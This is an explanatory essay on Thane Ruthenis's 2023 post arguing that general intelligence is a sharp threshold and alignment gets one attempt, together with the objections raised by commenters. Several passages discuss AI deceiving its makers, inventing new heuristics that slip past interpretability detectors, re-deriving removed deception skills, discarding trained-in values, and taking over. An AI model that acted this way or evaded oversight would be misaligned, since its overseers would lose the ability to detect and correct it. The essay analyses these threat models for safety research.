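# Thane Ruthenis's "A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment"

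## The post and the pessimistic view it defends

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* is an essay by Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It appeared at the start of May 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long debated those risks, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical work. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is a single capability that an AI system either has or lacks, and that people must therefore get alignment right on the first attempt with the first AI to gain it. The essay defends a pessimistic school of thought and offers an explanation of why its members disagree so sharply with most other researchers.

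Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want, including in situations its training did not cover. Programmers set up a neural network, score its outputs, and let an automatic procedure adjust the network's internal numbers until the scores improve, rather than writing the AI's behaviour line by line. The resulting system may behave well in tests for reasons nobody understands. Interpretability is the attempt to find those reasons by examining the network's internal workings to determine what it is computing.

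Engineers usually cope with this sort of ignorance by iteration. They build something, watch it fail and fix it. In alignment, this means testing methods on real AI systems and repairing them where they break. Ruthenis doubts that this can keep working once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Many people use that term for an AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. He uses it for any AI that contains, even in a weak form, one particular algorithm that can model any environment and use the model to plan, without trial and error in that environment. In the spring of 2023, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4, the obvious candidates were large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers often train further to follow instructions, reason or act. Ruthenis did not count them as AGI, though he admitted that some of their outputs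 made him nervous about his assumptions.

On his public profile, Ruthenis describes himself as an agent-foundations researcher. Agent foundations is the largely mathematical study of what agents, goals and models of the world are in general, without assuming a particular AI design. In September 2025 he published a five-post research agenda in this area, "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". He says it is meant for worlds in which alignment is "punishingly hard and we only get one try", and he offers readers between $5 and $100 for finding flaws in it. He was therefore still basing his work on the 2023 essay's view of alignment more than two years later.

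### Six claims and one belief

Ruthenis starts from the observation that alignment research has no settled paradigm, and that nearly every senior researcher has a different idea of what the core problem is. From this variety he picks out the cluster of opinions he considers the most "hardcore". He attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since long before the current AI boom, and to John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before founding a research centre of his own, does not share it, and nor, according to Ruthenis, do the staff of the major AI companies. The view comes to six claims:

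1. There is one shot. Capabilities will jump when a system becomes an AGI, and attempts to improve its alignment by iteration will fail. Either the first AGI is right or everyone dies.
2. The AGI's values must be exactly right. Rough alignment is not enough, an AI does not become kind merely by becoming clever, and alignment that holds in a weak system will probably not hold in a superintelligent one.
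3. Nobody can dodge the problem by limiting the AI. Developers cannot remove an AGI's goals, or take away its ability to deceive while keeping its ability to do advanced engineering, because these are at bottom the same ability. The only hope is an AGI that does not want to do harm.
4. Systems short of AGI cannot do the research for us. Ruthenis has in mind "oracles" that only answer questions, "simulators" that imitate a scientist at work, purpose-built research assistants, and "cyborgism", in which a person thinks in close partnership with a language model. Any system able to contribute something useful would itself need aligning first.
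5. Weak interpretability tools will not carry over to AGI, and neither will other ways of supervising or containing an AI.
6. Strong interpretability, perhaps built on results from agent foundations, is promising, but it is a high bar to clear.

The fourth claim conflicts most directly with AI companies' plans at the time. OpenAI was pursuing scalable oversight, in which AI models help people supervise other, more capable models. Ruthenis names that programme among those he expects to fail.

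Ruthenis says that he holds all six of these views because he believes general intelligence is binary, though a reader could accept some of them and reject others. On his account, a system either is an AGI or is not. An AGI is far more capable than the AIs before it and also thinks differently, so whatever people learned about aligning, interpreting or supervising those earlier systems stops applying. This is why he expects only one attempt at alignment, thinks it must be exact, and distrusts present-day tools. An AI that is not an AGI can do nothing transformative, which rules out a safe, limited system that still makes original discoveries.

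Ruthenis supports the threshold partly by an analogy with the theory of computation. Commenters on the Alignment Forum copy of the post disputed both the threshold and the conclusion that it leaves only one shot. Deriving all six claims from one premise makes the position unusually clear, but a reader who rejects that premise would need another reason to accept any of them.

Ruthenis states in a disclaimer that he does not represent the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth, who may well have other reasons for theirs. He is fairly confident that he has found a real difference between their thinking and that of most AI researchers, but he adds that they may disagree, and in fact do, with his framing or with the weight he gives this difference. In a footnote, he gives the example that Yudkowsky sometimes speaks of AIs that are "more general" than humans, such as one that could rewrite its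 own thinking to produce code without bugs. Ruthenis would say that the human and the AI run equally general algorithms, but that the AI's has freer access to the rest of its mind. He thinks this disagreement is largely about wording.

### Where the view comes from

Yudkowsky gave the one-shot claim its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of 43 points on why he expects AGI to kill everyone. He uses "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone runs an AI at a level of intelligence where, if it is misaligned, everybody dies. His examples include a system that can design microscopic machinery and pay someone over the internet to assemble the ingredients, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Researchers can collect all the information they like from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a failure that kills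 everyone. In his view, most of the danger comes from this lack of retries, and he thinks that with unlimited retries humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas work.

This part of the argument holds even if capabilities rise smoothly, because there would still be a first system strong enough to win. A more optimistic researcher can answer that the system just before it was only slightly weaker, so experience with that system should carry over. Under Ruthenis's binary premise, this doesn't follow, because the earlier system may have lacked the component that needs aligning. Yudkowsky argues instead that many problems appear only at high levels of intelligence. His example is an AI that deliberately behaves well to fool its makers. If this problem is typical in how early it appears, he reasons, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear even later. He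 also thinks fast capability gains are likely, though not certain, and expects them to break many safeguards at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the idea in material accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. They say developers have to align an AI "Before" it can kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment must then hold "After", when a superintelligence could kill them if it preferred to. The reviewer grants that there might be a warning, because an AI with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway for fear of stronger future rivals. But the reviewer thinks an AI that is 95 percent confident of succeeding would still be in a significantly new situation, which a failed early attempt would not have tested.

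Several of the other claims resemble claims in *AGI Ruin*. The third uses an example from there, that nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Yudkowsky also holds something close to the belief that generates Ruthenis's claims, namely that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that nothing comparable exists for alignment. A simple core makes a sudden transition more plausible but does not entail one. Ruthenis adds the claim that a system must have the whole core or none of it, which Yudkowsky does not make in that passage.

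Yudkowsky and Ruthenis also differ on values, at least in wording. Yudkowsky insists that he is not asking for an AI that shares exact human values. He would settle for a powerful AGI that carries out some world-changing task with a less than even chance of killing a billion people, and he complains that nobody is on course to achieve even that. Ruthenis's second claim sounds far stricter, but he closes by demanding a precise way of aiming an AGI. This is a requirement on the method and could apply to a modest target as well as an ambitious one, and if read that way, his claim is much closer to Yudkowsky's. They also differ in how much they hope for from interpretability. Yudkowsky objects that discovering a medium-strength system's plan to kill us does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system without such a plan, and that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches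 it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Ruthenis is pessimistic about weak interpretability tools but allows that strong ones might work.

Ruthenis identifies the step from a pre-AGI system to a mature AGI with the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for the jump in capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a January 2025 review of the debate, quotes his 2022 statement of the idea. Soares guesses that some team will at some point have an AI that begins to generalise well far outside its training, masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and more or less threatens the world by itself. He guesses that its alignment will turn out to be shallow at the same time. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and hunger and a liking for sex evolved because they helped with this. When humans became able to reason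 about genetic success, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms.

People still disagree about how much the analogy with evolution proves. Quintin Pope, a critic whose argument the review summarises, points out that humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than any other animal. If that is what made our species take off, LLMs already share the advantage, and no second leap of the same kind lies ahead. The reviewer replies that progress also depends on judging which ideas make sense and building on the ones that survive. At the time of the review, publicly available models did not do this in a lasting way to any significant degree, and an AI that did could go far beyond existing knowledge. This seems a fair answer to Pope, and it leaves a sharp turn possible. But it doesn't establish Ruthenis's premise, since a system could gradually acquire the abilities to judge ideas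 and build on them. The reviewer ends up mostly pessimistic, but also thinks little of the comparison with evolution and proposes a replacement.

The disagreement predates these texts. In a comment on Ruthenis's essay, cfoster0 noted that it had already appeared in the economist Robin Hanson's posts about "AI foom", slang for an AI going from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI might do this by improving itself, while Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations spread across many groups. Ruthenis partly distances himself from the more dramatic versions of foom. An AGI that stalled slightly above human ability would be enough for his argument, because people would have prepared nothing that could counter it.

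### How pessimistic the view is

Early in the essay, Ruthenis writes that creating an AGI without robustly solving alignment is certain to kill everyone. This is a conditional claim, not a prediction that humanity is finished. At the end he writes that he does not consider alignment impossible, or even too hard for people to realistically solve. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of doom at perhaps 90 percent or more. He quotes Wentworth as expecting survival with "better than a 50/50 chance", and says he leans towards Wentworth's estimate, though he gives no calculation for it.

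## The argument for a sharp threshold and a single chance

Ruthenis has to show that general intelligence has a sharp threshold and that crossing it undoes the measures people used to keep earlier systems safe. The argument in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* has nine steps.

### 1. Some capabilities are all or nothing

Ruthenis takes his first analogy from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. This simple device can run any computer algorithm. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, and therefore every other Turing-complete system. Nearly all programming languages are Turing-complete. The mechanical calculators of the century before the first electronic computers were not, because they could not choose their next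 operation based on an earlier result. Making such a calculator faster or giving it more digits would not have made it Turing-complete.

No physical computer is strictly Turing-complete, because none has infinite memory, but computer scientists usually ignore this limit. Ruthenis uses Turing-completeness to argue that an important capability can be either present or absent, with a large difference between a system that has it and one that just misses it. He also notes that it takes very little to reach this threshold, which his critics later used against him.

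### 2. Some tasks have only one correct method

His other analogy is to probability theory, which he regards as the one correct way to reason from limited information. This view rests on Cox's theorem. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked what rules a reasoner should follow when judging how plausible a statement is. He required that each plausibility be a real number, that plausibilities respect ordinary logic, and that two valid ways of calculating the same plausibility agree.

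Suppose that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and on that of A given B. Since "(A and B) and C" is logically equivalent to "A and (B and C)", the two must be equally plausible. If a more plausible part also always makes the whole more plausible, the only way to combine the plausibilities, once suitably rescaled, is to multiply them. A similar argument about negation shows that the plausibilities of A and not-A must add up to one. These are the usual laws of probability. Cox left some of his mathematical assumptions unstated, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a counterexample to the looser version, but later mathematicians repaired the theorem by adding conditions. There is also a betting argument for these laws. If a gambler's odds violate them, a bookmaker can offer the gambler a set of bets that lose money whatever happens.

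Having one correct method does not create a threshold, though. A forecaster can go from badly to slightly overconfident, getting closer to correct reasoning without crossing a threshold. In a comment on John Wentworth's LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Daniel Murfet suggested that AI might improve gradually too. Murfet gave some credence to the idea that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, approximately apply the laws of probability to the examples in their prompts. He expected the next generation to do so much more strongly.

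So only the Turing analogy can support the sharp threshold. Ruthenis uses probability theory to argue something else, that if only one algorithm can produce general intelligence, an AI that acquires it will be general in the way humans are, including being able to scheme.

### 3. People can model anything

Ruthenis claims that human intelligence is Turing-complete, in the sense that a person can imagine and reason about any mathematical object. We manage this with small working memories because we group things together and treat each group as one object. A chess player thinks of a long run of moves as a strategy, and an economist thinks of a mass of traders as a market. The new object follows its own rules. A ball does not behave like the particles inside it, and knowing grammar helps very little in understanding how plots work, yet people master the rules at each level.

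Ruthenis argues that if mathematics can describe everything in the universe, and complex things always consist of simpler ones, then humans can in principle understand any system. Some systems would be too big for one brain to hold, but he treats this as a shortage of memory that pen and paper can relieve. He sets it aside much as computer scientists ignore the finite memory of real machines.

### 4. An agent in a large world needs the same ability

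A real agent's mind is part of the world it acts in, so it is too small to hold a complete copy of that world and has to work from summaries. Ruthenis thinks this is feasible because the universe's patterns recur and compress well. But nobody knows in advance what kinds of objects the next summary will contain. The objects of quantum mechanics, biology and geopolitics have little in common, and an agent that could model only certain kinds would sooner or later get stuck. He concludes that the structure of reality requires agents to be able to model any kind of object, just as it requires reasoners to follow the laws of probability.

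Taken literally, this argument proves too much, since a beetle survives in a world it mostly cannot model. The argument is more convincing for agents that must cope with unfamiliar places, and Ruthenis put it that way in a 2022 comment to johnswentworth. He wrote that agents often meet situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and that where failure is fatal, this creates a direct pressure towards generality. He suspects that having to thrive in entirely new environments gave rise to human intelligence.

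Wentworth's post argues that training might produce something similar in a neural network because training tends to favour compact solutions, and one search procedure that works on many problems takes up less room than a separate routine for each. Ivan Vendrov, a commenter, doubted the claim about compactness. If it were right, he would expect engineers to be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- to a hundredfold, but in practice they managed about twofold before performance fell dramatically. Even so, the post substantially raised his expectation that search procedures would emerge inside trained networks.

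### 5. General intelligence always works towards a goal

Ruthenis defines general intelligence as a planning algorithm that can take any model the mind constructs and work out from it what to do. Constructing the model is a separate ability, which he equates with Turing-completeness. A mind with that ability but no general planner could describe a new environment and would still have to learn by trial and error how to act there. Ruthenis argues that because the planner needs the model-builder, it has the same sharp threshold. But a planner might accept every model and still plan much better with some than with others, which weakens the argument.

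His example is tic-tac-toe. Suppose you had forgotten the game, heard the rules again, and had an hour to think before playing a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. You would expect to win easily. You would prepare by looking at the rules and seeing that the centre square is a good place to start, rather than by imagining one random game after another. Ruthenis semi-formalizes this idea in a follow-up from the same month, *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. A heuristic is a record that in environment E, for someone with goal G, action A tends to work. If you already know the structure of E, you can calculate A from E and G, and practice adds no information. The argument depends on already knowing that structure, and he concedes that practice is often the most efficient way to learn it. He also concedes that a glance at the rules of tic-tac-toe yields a good move but not necessarily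 the best one.

Wentworth describes how an algorithm can produce heuristics for unfamiliar problems by dropping most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using the solution as a guide to the original. In a maze, you can ignore the walls, see that the shortest route would then be a straight line, and first explore the passages that bring you closer to the exit. But Wentworth only requires a general-purpose search to handle a broad range of problems. Breadth comes in degrees, so his account gives Ruthenis a mechanism but doesn't establish a sharp threshold.

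Ruthenis offers five descriptions of general intelligence and finds a goal in every one:

- It is the ability to navigate any environment by forming new concepts and using them. They have to be used for something.
- It generates heuristics, and a rule for doing well presupposes some standard of success.
- It is a principled way of consulting one's knowledge, so that even a surprising fact comes into play at once. Each query looks for an answer that meets some specification.
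- It is agency: adapting instantly when circumstances change, while staying aimed at the outcome.
- It is autonomy, which means staying on track across different environments and levels of abstraction.

In Ruthenis's account, the algorithm for general reasoning can serve any objective, so an AGI need not have one fixed goal. But every step of the reasoning is a step towards some outcome, and running the algorithm without an objective would be like "a query on an empty string". Needing an objective for each use doesn't make a system pursue lasting aims against its makers' wishes. A route planner needs a destination every time you use it, but it has no aims of its own. To reach his conclusion, Ruthenis also has to explain where an AI's objectives come from, which he does only when he turns to trained-in values.

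### 6. The algorithm may form before its effects show

Ruthenis concedes that a system may acquire general intelligence some time before it becomes dangerous. Humans, for example, spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after their brains reached modern size. Minds with the same algorithm for general intelligence can differ in how much computing power it gets, how often they use it, how easily instincts override it, and how skilfully they direct it. He thinks humans are not superintelligent for the same reasons, since our brains are limited and we can't freely rewrite our instincts.

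He guesses that the algorithm appears once a network has a "critical mass" of heuristics and concepts, when some component that links them, perhaps a planner, becomes what security researchers call a weird machine, a part of a program that can be made to run computations nobody designed it for. He predicts that the resulting AGI would be fairly powerful from the start, but for the sake of argument he assumes a weak one, in which heuristics still control most behaviour. Developers could in theory experiment on such a system and survive their mistakes, but he gives three reasons why they probably won't benefit from this.

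**Developers who study a weak AGI would learn about the wrong thing.** The general algorithm contributes almost nothing in a weak AGI, so alignment and interpretability techniques that ignore it would work well, and a technique aimed at it would look like a waste of effort. By the time the algorithm dominates and developers can no longer ignore it, the AI is probably already much smarter than they are.

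**An AI could go from weak to strongly superintelligent in a few steps of training.** Ruthenis calls this possibility an "agency overhang". In 2023 developers hardly knew how to train AIs to be goal-directed, yet models were already very capable. If someone found out how to encourage general intelligence even slightly, the new algorithm would start with far more computing power and training than it needed. Developers might try to prevent the jump by continuously scanning the network for the algorithm and stopping training the moment it formed. Ruthenis thinks this could be part of a workable plan, but the tools did not exist, frequent pauses could be expensive, and the AI they extracted might already be close to causing a catastrophe.

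**People may not recognise a weak AGI.** An AI that outputs only gibberish is not an AGI, and one that has outsmarted its keepers and taken over the world surely is. Between those extremes, behaviour alone does not show whether an AI is an AGI. A large enough set of heuristics can look like general intelligence, and Ruthenis thinks this was already making LLMs hard to judge.

The agency overhang is an alternative to the other two worries, since either there is no usable window or there is one and developers waste it. All three would look much less serious if researchers could reliably detect the algorithm inside a network, so a great deal of Ruthenis's pessimism depends on the state of interpretability.

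### 7. Old safeguards do not fit the new way of thinking

Four of the consequences Ruthenis draws, if they follow at all, follow from a change in how the AI thinks and don't require a sudden jump in ability. At the threshold, an AI that has relied on a fixed set of heuristics from training becomes able to make new ones for itself.

An interpretability tool developed on earlier systems, for example, might find the heuristics involved in deception and raise an alarm when they become active. But an AGI could devise new heuristics that achieve the same thing indirectly, and the tool would not be set up to detect them. Developers could prevent this by stopping the AI from forming new heuristics, but then it would no longer be general.

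Removing dangerous skills fails for the same reason. Developers can suppress the parts of an earlier AI that handle deception or harm, but an AGI with a strong enough general algorithm can work out the missing skills again.

Ruthenis also argues that we can't rely on trained-in values to last. Suppose that training has given an AI a strong habit of rejecting plans that harm people. The habit responds to particular kinds of harm, described in the concepts the AI had during training. Once the AI thinks in new concepts, a harmful plan may not trigger the habit, and the general algorithm could get rid of it without resistance. Ruthenis compares this to someone overcoming a phobia through exposure therapy, or a kind person who talks themselves into endorsing murder on detached utilitarian grounds. An AGI's goals might grow out of its old habits, as human moral philosophy grows out of instincts,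 but he thinks the outcome depends on all its initial desires in a way nobody can predict. Even a very strong concern for people might not survive, though he admits that the original alignment would not necessarily break.

Weaker AIs could serve as overseers only if people already roughly knew how to align them, which for Ruthenis limits the choice to systems short of AGI. Those cannot keep up with an AI whose thinking keeps changing, and any that could would be AGIs themselves. If ability rose gradually, though, an aligned weak AGI could supervise a slightly stronger one, and so on upwards. Ruthenis accepts that an aligned AGI could help align others, so to rule out this approach he has to show that developers can't get the first weak AGI right. For that he relies on the difficulty of using a weak AGI.

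### 8. A limited AI is either useless or dangerous

Ruthenis argues that developers can't avoid the control problem by settling for something less than AGI, because the same algorithm makes an AI both useful and dangerous. In his view, this applies even to an AI meant to be superhuman only at mathematics, which isn't really one domain. Its fields deal with objects that behave in drastically different ways, and inventing a new field means mastering concepts that nobody has used before. An AI able to do that could also invent deception. An AI built for engineering would be more dangerous still, since it would also need detailed knowledge of the physical world. In December 2023 he restated the point in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, writing that the limit on what existing AIs can achieve and the limit on how much harm they can do are "the same limit".

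This argument needs a threshold but not a jump. Ruthenis's contrast between mathematics and engineering weakens it a little, because an AI that has the machinery for deception but knows nothing about people is much less threatening than one that has read the internet.

When Ruthenis wrote, many people placed their hopes in simulators. They thought a model that only predicts text could imitate a scientist or a schemer without wanting anything itself, just as the laws of physics permit dangerous agents without being one. Ruthenis replies that the model consists of heuristics and does not literally simulate the world, which would take far too much computing power. If training pushed it to general intelligence, he argues, those heuristics would steer a goal-directed algorithm, as in any other AGI, and there is no special reason to expect its goal to be accurate text prediction. He expects the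 AI to have desires only loosely related to prediction and then to reflect on them, with unpredictable and probably lethal results. Here too, a change in how the system works would be enough to make it dangerous, if one accepts that it would acquire desires of its own.

Ruthenis's case against AI research assistants depends on the size of the jump in ability. He rules them out because any useful one would itself need aligning, but he has already allowed for AGIs too weak to take over. Some of these might do original research, slowly and under guard, unless ability rises so fast that developers never get to use them.

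### 9. A sudden jump leaves no second attempt

Ruthenis compares the jump to grokking, in which a neural network abruptly gets much better at something after a long period of training. He says training assembles the machinery bit by bit, and the pieces then snap together. He thinks the arrival of a mature AGI would be the most extreme case of this. Wentworth had also said that a system might improve rapidly if it "groks" general-purpose search, especially if it had already learned many general heuristics. The comparison with grokking makes an abrupt change in behaviour plausible, but it also implies a gradual build-up inside the network, which Ruthenis says very strong interpretability tools might detect.

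Another reason he expects acceleration is that an AI can improve through its own thinking once it can form and use its own concepts. Until then, improvement has to come from something outside it, such as more training or trial and error. Afterwards, each new concept helps it to form others. He compares this to a person practising a skill or a civilisation developing its industry.

The claim that we get only one chance depends on this last step, or on nobody noticing the weak AGI in time. If ability grew slowly and researchers knew what to look for, their safeguards might still fail at the threshold, but the researchers could see the failure and build better ones. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* describes how they might miss the weak AGI. A researcher correctly concludes that existing AIs are safe, and later finds a small design change that removes one of their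 limitations. The change also removes the property that made them safe, but the researcher doesn't notice and trains a much larger version, still thinking of it as an LLM with "a tiny tweak".

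## Objections from less pessimistic readers, and the replies

The longest argument in the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* began when cfoster0, who saw no "binary intelligence property left for us to unlock", asked Ruthenis what the world would look like if there were no sharp threshold. Ruthenis answered that people would generalise worse and would keep running into things they could not understand. For example, an octopus might perform a series of actions that reliably benefited it, and no human could work out why. But he said we always seem to work it out. Some animals beat us at particular tasks, but we can reconstruct what they noticed, what they did and why it worked. He took this as a sign that human understanding is fully general.

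cfoster0 thought this had a simpler explanation. Whatever works reliably works through regular mechanisms, so patient investigation should uncover them bit by bit. Early humans probably found the world as baffling as other animals did, until language let them pool what they had learned and build better tools. Ruthenis replied that investigating the world in this way is itself a special ability. A calculator has no internal state that amounts to having learned a new branch of physics, and he believed the same of animals.

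The argument from animals is weak. As another commenter observed, we could be smarter than octopuses without having reached a ceiling. A different reader asked how we would find out if Ruthenis was wrong, since "we don't know what we don't know". A process beyond our understanding might look like noise to us. The calculator example shows that some systems lack generality, but not that there is nothing between a calculator and a person.

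### Did computers cross the threshold long ago?

cfoster0 also turned the comparison with Turing-completeness against Ruthenis. The bar is extremely low. Rule 110, a row of on-off cells that each update according to their own state and their two neighbours', already meets it. It is also the last such bar, and after it improvement comes mostly from more memory and better programs. If minds are like this, the neural networks of 1995 may already have been over the threshold. Ruthenis could then be right that lessons from below the threshold don't carry over, and researchers could still iterate, because the systems they work on would all be above it.

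Ruthenis said that if general intelligence were that simple, programmers writing rules by hand would have produced it last century, and we would find the same algorithm in calculators, sorting programs and image recognition. He thinks general intelligence becomes useful only when it has a complicated model of the world and a large stock of heuristics to work with. cfoster0 answered that useful abilities can be hard to reach even if the threshold is low, because having a universal machine does not make it easy to find a program that does what you want. This seems right, so the failure of hand-written AI to match people is weak evidence about where the threshold is.

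cfoster0 then asked which part of a mind was supposed to change suddenly, and distinguished three possibilities:

- **Architecture**, the machinery that a mind runs on. There is a real threshold here, but humans, many other animals and long-existing computers have all passed it.
- **Algorithm**, the basic method of learning and planning. General-purpose methods exist, though none is efficient at everything. Other animals remember, pursue goals and experiment, so cfoster0 saw no reason to credit humans with a secret method.
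- **Content**, what the mind has learned. Humans pulled far ahead here because language and culture let knowledge accumulate. But it accumulated continuously, and AI developers are used to supervising changes in what a network has learned. "Why will this blindside us?" cfoster0 asked.

Ruthenis chose architecture, but his own definition pairs a model-builder, the part that corresponds to Turing-completeness, with a general planner, which is an algorithm.

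cfoster0 replied that such planners already exist, at least on paper. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It plans with every possible model, but no real computer can run it. As far as cfoster0 knew, switching to practical approximations of it had improved results much less than other changes had. This is probably the most damaging point in the exchange. If a planner can be fully general and nearly useless, generality alone does not make an AI dangerous. It also has to be efficient, and efficiency comes in degrees. Ruthenis's essay even quotes a passage about universal algorithms that would need computers bigger than the universe. He could claim that efficient general planning has a threshold of its own, but the Turing analogy gives no support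 for that.

Ruthenis's other evidence came from how people learn. An animal that finds a new fruit has to taste it, and learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether to eat it. In his tic-tac-toe example, a person can learn from the rules alone, which Ruthenis credits to the general planner. But as cfoster0 pointed out, an animal with the same planner couldn't learn this way either, because nobody can explain the rules to it. The example therefore can't separate the effect of a special planner from the effect of language.

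cfoster0 eventually asked why anyone should add a hidden property to the explanation of humans' lead over other animals if language and culture were enough to explain it. Ruthenis replied that the two explanations were the same, because a species without general intelligence could not have language or culture. But he had earlier granted that other animals might have the general algorithm and run it on less impressive content. If so, acquiring the algorithm did not by itself put humans ahead, and human history is no longer evidence for a jump at the threshold.

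Ruthenis suggested that he and cfoster0 could get no further without mathematical frameworks and experiments. cfoster0 agreed that whether language required new planning machinery was an empirical question, but by the end still saw no need for a distinctively human property. Another reader held a similar position. Joseph Henrich's books on cultural evolution had suggested to them that people gradually built up the ability to handle abstract problems, helped by inventions such as writing. When this reader tried to treat general intelligence as binary, they alternated between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals and LLMs do. Ruthenis may be right that language needed a special planner, but nothing he offered in the thread favours that over the cultural explanation.

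### A jump that ends below human level

Another commenter asked whether any humans have general intelligence and, if so, why an AGI would be able to take over the world when people generally can't. If no humans have it, the commenter asked, why believe it exists? Ruthenis answered that nearly everyone has it, and that there is no reason for an AGI's abilities to stop at the limits of the human brain.

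The commenter suggested that the sudden part of the rise in ability might end at or below human level, followed by slower growth rather than a stall. Developers would then have a general but manageable AI to learn from. Ruthenis accepted the distinction between slower growth and a stall. His essay already allows for a weak AGI, so the remaining dispute was over whether anyone could make use of one. The exchange is easiest to follow on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*.

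The commenter also wondered why a weak AGI would escape the limits that hold people back, since existing models could not get more computing power or retrain themselves unless people arranged it. Ruthenis expected ordinary training to strengthen the general component's control over the rest of the network. The commenter could not see how this would happen in existing kinds of networks without something exotic, such as a model that treats text as a programming language and writes instructions to control its own next steps. Ruthenis said he had something like that in mind, and that an AGI would almost certainly need some way to reprogram itself while running. In response, the commenter suggested finding out which changes to AI designs would provide that ability and avoiding them.

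They also proposed adding resources very slowly to an AI close to human level. Ruthenis called this "workable at the core" but thought even an AI equal to a human genius could cause extinction. He compared experimenting on a slightly superhuman AI to handling an extremely dangerous chemical with bare hands, with all of humanity at stake. He wanted to catch an AGI at or below average human ability, though at that level its behaviour would be least likely to reveal what it was.

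One commenter doubted that a mildly superhuman AI could clearly defeat everyone, because it might not have the computing power to do the equivalent of a billion years of work. They suggested making the world harder to attack so that researchers could study such systems more safely, and Ruthenis agreed that this would be useful.

The claim that we get only one chance at alignment depends on the gap between the capability level at which developers can recognise an AGI and the level at which a mistake with it would kill everyone. With a wide gap, developers could iterate even if Ruthenis is right about the threshold. His claim requires the gap to be narrow, or training to cross it in a few steps, and neither follows from general intelligence being binary.

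### Smooth causes and sharp effects

The commenter agreed that universality is binary when Ruthenis asked where they still disagreed. But the commenter expected its causes, such as the complexity and generality of a system's heuristics, to grow fairly smoothly until these passed the necessary level. They saw no reason for ability to jump at that point, or for alignment problems to change much in character.

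A different reader, who thought it strange to score GPT-4 as zero for general intelligence, suggested comparing it to a geometric series. Start with a quantity a and make each new term r times the one before:

a + ar + ar² + ar³ + …

If S is the total and a is the first term, everything after a is r times the whole series. So S = a + rS, which gives S = a/(1−r) as long as r is between 0 and 1.

| r | Total |
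|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2a |
| 0.6 | 2.5a |
| 0.75 | 4a |
| 0.9 | 10a |
| 0.99 | 100a |
| 1 | no finite total |

The reader likened this to a nuclear chain reaction. For an AI, r might stand for the number of further useful ideas that each new idea leads to. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2a to 2.5a, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, a slightly smaller step, increases the total from 10a to 100a. A smooth cause can therefore have a very sharp effect, so Ruthenis's argument for a sudden change in ability does not require a sudden change inside the network.

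The example helps his critics too, because nothing new appears in the system at r = 1. An AI at 0.9 works the same way as one at 1.1, so what researchers learn from one might well apply to the other. Researchers who could measure r would also see the danger coming. If they watched only the total and tested after every increase of 0.1 in r, they would get 10a on the last test before the total grew without limit.

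Ruthenis also expected a sharp change because of feedback, since an AGI could improve through its own thinking. The commenter agreed that this could start a new feedback loop but pointed out that others already exist, such as AI helping researchers build better AI, and asked why the new one should be so much more powerful. Ruthenis replied that existing data may be enough to determine undiscovered laws of physics or ways of engineering. If so, a superintelligence could find them by thinking, which is faster than doing experiments. He cited AI systems that predict protein folding better than any method people had devised by hand.

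Protein folding is a favourable case, because the data needed to solve it already existed. A reader of *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* gave pinball as a counterexample. Nobody, however intelligent, could play a particular table expertly from a photograph, because the ball's path depends on tiny irregularities and wear. A superintelligence would need far fewer practice games than a person, but it would need some games or measurements. Ruthenis answered that the laws of physics are much simpler than a pinball table and that everything provides evidence about them. But a working machine also depends on the details of its materials. The need for experiments would slow each round of the feedback loop without breaking it. The commenter described the difference as compressing 500 years of research into 50 years instead of five weeks, which would give people much more time to react.

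### Agents, values, skills and long chains of assumptions

One commenter, who had recently published *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, agreed with much of the essay but expected a different kind of AGI. They thought it would probably be an LLM that reasoned step by step in words and had added memory and tools. Such an agent would become general gradually, by looking things up, experimenting and storing what it learned. Because people could read its reasoning, they would get "a few shots" at alignment. The commenter still put the chance of doom at about 50 percent, partly because they agreed that an AI's reflection on its values is unpredictable.

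Ruthenis answered the point about readable reasoning in a separate discussion of whether people think in language. He believes that verbal thought is mostly a translation, and that whatever chooses the next word does the real thinking. If so, an agent's written reasoning may leave out what matters most. That weakens the hope of reading an AI's thoughts, but it doesn't imply that the change to general intelligence would be more sudden.

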